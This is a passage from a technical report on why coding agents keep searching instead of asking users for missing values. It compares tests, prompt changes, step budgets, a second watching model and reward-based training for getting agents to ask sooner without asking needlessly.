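The table shows what each explanation predicts for the version without the value. It assumes that an accurate agent starts with an estimate of 50%, an overoptimistic one starts with 95%, and each search has a 10% chance of finding the value if it is there. If an agent would have stopped earlier, its later estimates would come from a prepared search history.

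| Explanation | Estimate at the start, after 30 failures and after 60 | When the agent asks if a question costs 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| None (accurate agent) | 50%, 4%, 0.2% | After 11 failures |
| 1. Starts too optimistic | 95%, 45%, 3% | After 39 failures |
| 2. Doesn't learn from failures | 50%, 50%, 50% | Never |
| 3. Doesn't act on being stuck | 50%, 4%, 0.2% | Late or never |
| 4. Treats asking as costly or forbidden | 50%, 4%, 0.2% | After 11 failures, but late or never if the instructions don't mention asking |
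| 5. Trained to finish alone | 50%, 4%, 0.2% | Late or never |

A single estimate after 30 failures couldn't distinguish explanation 1 from explanation 2, because both predict about 50%. After 60 failures, explanation 1 predicts 3%, while explanation 2 still predicts 50%.

Raising the penalty for asking a question from 40 to 200 points should make the accurate agent ask after 28 failed searches instead of 11, and the overoptimistic agent after 56 instead of 39, an increase of 17 for both. Searching longer when the penalty rises therefore shows that an agent takes the penalty into account, but not that its estimates are accurate. If the agent ignores the penalty and its estimates are low, explanations 3 and 5 become more likely.

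An agent might also be so averse to asking that a sentence of permission doesn't change its behavior. A tester can check for this by offering an alternative with the same penalty as asking, such as reporting that the value is missing and leaving the setting unchanged. An agent that avoids only questions should take this option, while one that can't respond to being stuck, or that insists on finishing, should keep searching.

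Explanations 3 and 5 are the hardest to tell apart, because training could be the reason an agent doesn't act on what it recognises. The tester could copy a session in which the agent's estimate has fallen below 5% and tell the copy to choose between searching, asking and answering. If the copy chooses to ask, the agent probably hadn't considered asking before. If the copy still prefers to search or guess, a learned preference for finishing alone is more likely. A firmer test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a user who answers questions and one without, and run both through the experiment.

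Even if agents with high estimates ask later, something else, such as general persistence, could cause both the high estimates and the late asking. To find out whether the estimates themselves matter, the tester has to change them. One group of agents could work on a set of tasks where the files contain the value half the time, and another on a set where they contain it 95% of the time. Each group would be told its true figure in otherwise identical words. The comparison would use only tasks that appear in both sets and lack the value. At 40 points per question, agents that act on accurate estimates should ask after 11 failures in the first group and 39 in the second.

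If the groups' estimates differ as expected but they ask at the same point in the search, overconfidence probably isn't what keeps these agents searching. If the second group asks much later, beliefs about the search affect when agents ask, and the runs without a stated figure can show whether agents' estimates are normally too high. About 100 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% in the share of runs that contain a question. The runs should cover many tasks, because a hundred attempts at the timeout task would mainly show how agents deal with timeouts.

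## Changing the agent so that it asks sooner

A developer can make an agent ask sooner without first finding out why it searches for so long. Changing the agent's instructions takes the least work, limiting its searches or adding a second model to watch it takes more, and training it further takes the most. Any of these changes can also make the agent ask when it doesn't need to, so the developer has to count needless questions too.

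### Instructions and tools

In HiL-Dynamics (May 2026), Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that programmers use for real work. With standard instructions, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both harnesses have a built-in tool for asking questions, but the agents rarely used it. Trinh and colleagues found that harnesses sometimes discourage or block questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

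They then gave the agents a file explaining when and how to ask, reinforced the advice in the main instructions, and added a second tool for asking questions. With the best settings they found, Codex solved 53% of tasks and Claude Code 15%, both well below the 80–90% that agents reach when they have all the information. The agents used the added tool much more effectively than the built-in one, so a developer whose agent never asks should first check whether the harness lets it ask questions.

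Two changes to the wording of the instructions had very different effects. The first banned the agent from inferring answers from the project's code. The original instructions let it skip a question it could answer from the codebase, but the new ones said that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". This change raised Claude Code's success rate by 22%, which must be a relative increase because its best score was only 15%. Codex did not benefit.

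The second change combined the ban with a demand to ask, telling the agent that it would fail the task if it didn't. Codex's questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and its success rate from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of tasks, slightly below its best result.

Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that Claude Code stays silent when it thinks it can work out the answer, while Codex responds strongly to direct orders. In the timeout task, Claude Code might see 30 seconds in a configuration file and decide it doesn't need to ask, despite instructions about asking. The ban removes that reason for not asking. This is consistent with an agent that overestimates what it can infer, but Trinh and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, and a ban could also make an agent with accurate beliefs ask more. They also say the ban didn't help Codex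 because it was already asking about as much as it could. That is hard to reconcile with 0.5 questions per attempt, unless they tested the ban on a version that already had other advice about asking.

Some of the improvement may only have undone the effect of the harness. In SWE-agent, the research harness used for the original benchmark, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the programming tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15%. If HiL-Dynamics used the same tasks, tuning raised Codex well above the SWE-agent result but only brought Claude Code back to it.

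The main side effect of these instructions is needless questions, which HiL-Bench can't measure because all of its tasks are missing information. In a real project, the ban could lead an agent to ask how the team names its files when it could find out by looking in the folder. Strong encouragement to ask made Llama ask needless questions in Ambig-SWE.

A narrower rule might avoid this. The agent would accept a value from the files only if something there shows that the request refers to it. It could then use 12 seconds from the operations notes, but not 30 seconds from a configuration file.

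*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, suggests putting such rules in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. One example rule is to ask if the request mentions a service that isn't in the repository, which is specific enough for an agent to follow. Another example tells the agent that guessing fails 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from a benchmark of self-contained programming problems, and in another study that the post discusses, agents that couldn't ask still solved 55% of tasks with missing details. So a developer who wants to give the agent a failure rate should measure it on the project's own tasks.

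### Step budgets

A step budget limits how many searches an agent can make before it has to do something else. The harness enforces the limit regardless of the agent's confidence, so it can stop an overconfident agent as well as one that keeps searching despite low confidence of finding the answer. If the run ends when the budget runs out, the agent is left with a guess or no answer. It is more useful for the harness to prompt the agent at that point to state what is missing and ask for it.

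However, a budget also stops searches that would have succeeded. Like the stopping rule, the table assumes that each search has a 10% chance of finding a value that the team has written down, and that a question counts as 20 searches. The agent always asks when its budget runs out. In one project the team has written down 60% of the values the agent needs, and in the other 95%.

| Budget (searches) | Findable values it misses | Average cost, 60% written down | Average cost, 95% written down | Runs with a question, 95% written down |
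|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 19.5 | 16.4 | 61% |
| 10 | 35% | 20.1 | 14.3 | 38% |
| 20 | 12% | 22.7 | 12.7 | 17% |
| 40 | 1% | 30.1 | 12.6 | 6% |

A budget of five searches is close to the best for the first project. In the second, the same budget makes the agent ask in 61% of runs, although only 5% of runs need a person. The best budget there is 28 searches, which uses the equivalent of 12.4 searches per run on average. A developer who doesn't know how well a team documents its decisions could start with a budget of 10, which uses the equivalent of at most 2 searches more than the best budget in either project.

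The harness can also count only the searches since the last relevant discovery. An agent that keeps finding clues can then continue, while one that opens file after file without learning anything has to stop. But somebody has to decide what counts as relevant. If every new timeout in the code resets the count, an agent in a large repository could search for hours.

An agent needs to ask some questions before its search budget runs out. When Gulati and colleagues supplied a missing goal after 10% of the usual actions on short tool-use tasks, agents did almost as well as with complete instructions (78% compared with 80%). Those tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark fell on the first or second action. If an agent is already acting on a guess about the goal, asking after five searches would be too late. The agent should therefore check that it understands the goal before it changes anything,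 and use the budget for details such as the timeout.

### A second model that watches

A second model can look for missing information while the first one works. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tested this in *Ask or Assume?*, using software problems from SWE-bench Verified with details removed. One agent explored and edited the code while another read the record of its work and looked for gaps in the request.

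The table shows the share of problems solved. The paper's abstract gives the results for Claude with one agent and with a separate detector, and the other figures come from *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*.

| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing, no questions | 54.8% | not reported |
| One agent that works and asks | 61.2% | 61.6% |
| Separate agent detects gaps | 69.4% | 69.4% |
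| Full instructions | 70.4% | 72.8% |

Letting a single Claude agent ask questions added 6.4 percentage points, and the separate detector added another 8.2. The agents also asked sooner with the detector. When Claude worked alone, 44% of its questions came late in the run. With the detector, 42% came early and 43% in the middle, leaving about 15% late. Asking earlier should mean less work to undo, but the reported figures don't include the number of steps saved.

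The system with Claude asked about 69% of the problems and solved 66% of those. The overall results imply that the agent that couldn't ask solved about 44% of the same problems, so the answers seem to have helped a great deal. On the problems where the system didn't ask, it solved 77%, and the agent that couldn't ask did equally well. Neither agent received extra information on those problems, so similar results are to be expected, although the blog post cites them as evidence that the system correctly identified when a question was unnecessary. The high success rate is better evidence that the missing details mattered less there. Since every request in the test lacked something, the results don't show how often the detector would interrupt work on a complete request.

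Edwards and Schuster's design separates detection from coding, but the second agent also adds computation and a new set of instructions. A single agent that pauses every ten steps to answer the detector's questions might do as well. Comparing the two designs would show whether a developer needs a second model.

The number of tokens a monitor uses depends mostly on how often it reads the history. In the earlier example of an eighty-step search, a monitor that read the whole history after every step would roughly double the input tokens. Reading it every ten steps would add about 620,000 tokens, or 11%, but the agent could run up to ten more searches before the monitor detected a problem.

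A monitor for stalled searches could use the same design. It would look for repeated queries, long stretches without finding anything relevant, and doubts that the agent has written down but not acted on. Asking the monitor which piece of information is missing and who would know it is more promising than asking whether the task will succeed, because most of Kaddour and colleagues' second agents were poor at telling successful runs from failed ones.

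A script takes less compute than a second model but can be too crude. The blog post proposes one that stops the agent if more than three lines of code define a class whose name contains a common word such as "service" or "client". Because the script doesn't take the request into account, in a large project it would stop the agent from changing the payment client's timeout even if the developer had asked for exactly 12 seconds.

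### Rewarding relevant questions in training

Training can change an agent's behaviour without developers writing rules for each harness. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on HiL-Bench tasks using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, and kept 30 tasks of each kind for testing.

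The reward for each attempt was

0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of blockers found

On a task with four blockers, an agent that asks nothing gets a reward of 0. One that asks four questions and resolves all four blockers gets 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. If it also asks twelve irrelevant questions, its reward falls to 1.0.

With these values, the reward only lightly discourages needless questions. On the same task, a question that uncovers a new blocker earns 0.3 for being relevant and 0.25 for the additional share of blockers found, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward if the question has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new blocker. An agent that maximized this reward would ask even when it expected five out of six such questions to be irrelevant. A developer whose users are busy should raise the penalty.

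Trinh and colleagues report that the training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved for both kinds of task. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. They show these results in a chart but don't give the figures in the text. With 30 test tasks, each task is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a ten-point gain would mean three more solved tasks.

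They conclude that the model learned a general ability to recognise uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer between domains supports this, but a model that had only learned to ask more often would also find more blockers in both domains, because every task contains some. Testing the trained model on tasks without blockers would help separate the two explanations.

Like Ask-F1, the reward does not depend on when the agent asks, so the training might not shorten searches. Adding tasks without blockers would teach the agent when not to ask, and a small penalty for each search would encourage it to ask sooner. The penalty needs care because Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary efficiency reward made a model drift towards using no tools.

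### Questions that a user can answer

HiL-Bench treats all its blockers alike and assumes that somebody knows the answers. In *Asking What Matters* (April 2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied which questions about software problems help most and which a user can answer.

Researchers withheld different kinds of information from 700 problem descriptions, and an agent's overall success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the strongest association with failure. Missing details about how to implement the solution came second, and missing descriptions of the expected behaviour had a weaker association. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

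The paper says that the most useful information is not what people most often leave out, but its figures conflict on this point. In the text, 65% of unclear reports lack the expected behaviour and 33% lack error information. The table reverses these two numbers. If the table is right, users most often leave out error information, which is what the agent needs most.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig judged a question answerable by the user if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to ask the user to report or do something concrete, such as share an error message, name the Python version or run a command. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's internal workings or the "optimal version". "Which value did operations agree on?" is a better question about the timeout than "What is the best timeout?" If the developer wasn't in the call, the agent should ask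 who was.

They used these findings to train CLARITI, a version of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 that writes questions for a separate coding agent. The training rewarded questions that didn't repeat the report, were specific to the problem, could be answered from the original report, and asked for the more useful kinds of information. The table shows the results on 250 problems, with GPT-5 playing the user.

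| Who wrote the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem | Questions the user could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information, even though users could answer only 37% of its questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

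When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, still slightly above the 22.4% without any questions. GPT-5 nano did better with about the same share of answerable questions (34%). The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text, but these results show only that poor questions can be nearly useless, not that they are worse than asking none.

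CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding agent starts, so it can't shorten a search already under way. A developer could call a similar model when the budget runs out to turn the agent's list of gaps into one or two questions the user can answer.

### Whether agents will ask too much

Needless questions are a risk. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 needed about fourteen questions for each additional task it solved. In Edwards and Schuster's system, Kimi K2.6 asked questions on about 87% of the problems and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude on the problems where it asked any. Both solved 69.4% overall, so Kimi would have taken up far more of a developer's time for the same result.

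Usage data suggest that Claude Code, at least, did not ask constantly in early 2026. In February, Anthropic published a study of how people use it, which covered 500,000 interactive sessions according to captions reprinted by MarketNews. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

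Many of these questions did not concern missing information. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the study's most common reasons for stopping: 35% of stops offered a choice between approaches, 21% sought diagnostic information and 13% clarified a vague request. If the proportions were the same on the most complex goals, Claude stopped to clarify a vague request in only about 2% of turns. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions, again about 2% of turns). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude seemed stuck or slow.

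So users still volunteered information that Claude hadn't asked for, and some stopped searches themselves. They may also have supplied context that Claude would have found a few steps later. We can't tell from the study whether Claude asked too much or too little, because a count of questions doesn't show which were necessary. A developer can find out on a smaller scale by having users mark each question as useful, already answered in the files, or impossible to answer.

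### An acceptance test

Before keeping a change, a developer should compare the agent with and without it on tasks not used in tuning. Each task needs a complete version and a matching version with information missing, and in some runs nobody should be available to answer the agent's questions. The table lists what to check.

| Version of the task | Must improve | Must not worsen |
|---|---|---|
| The value can't be found, but a person knows it | Runs with a relevant question by the tenth search; runs with the right value | Questions per run that the person can't answer |
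| The value is in the files | – | Runs in which the agent finds and uses it without asking |
| The request is complete | – | Success rate; runs with a question; tokens per run |
| The value can't be found and nobody answers | – | Runs in which the agent openly reports what is missing |

The developer should decide in advance how much worsening is acceptable and run enough tests to detect it. If the agent asks no questions in 100 runs on complete requests, the true rate of asking on such requests could still be as high as 3%.

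If a change improves one figure and worsens another, whether to keep it depends on how often each situation comes up in the team's work. Suppose that 10 of a team's next 100 tasks involve a value that nobody wrote down, and that the team counts a wrong value as equal to 100 wasted search steps and a question as equal to 20. If the change leads the agent to ask in time on 6 of those 10 tasks, it saves 600 steps and uses 120 on the questions, for a net saving of 480. The change is then worth keeping only if it adds fewer than 24 needless questions across all 100 tasks, not counting any searches it saves.

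The developer should repeat the test whenever the model or harness changes, because the same wording could have a very different effect on the next version.
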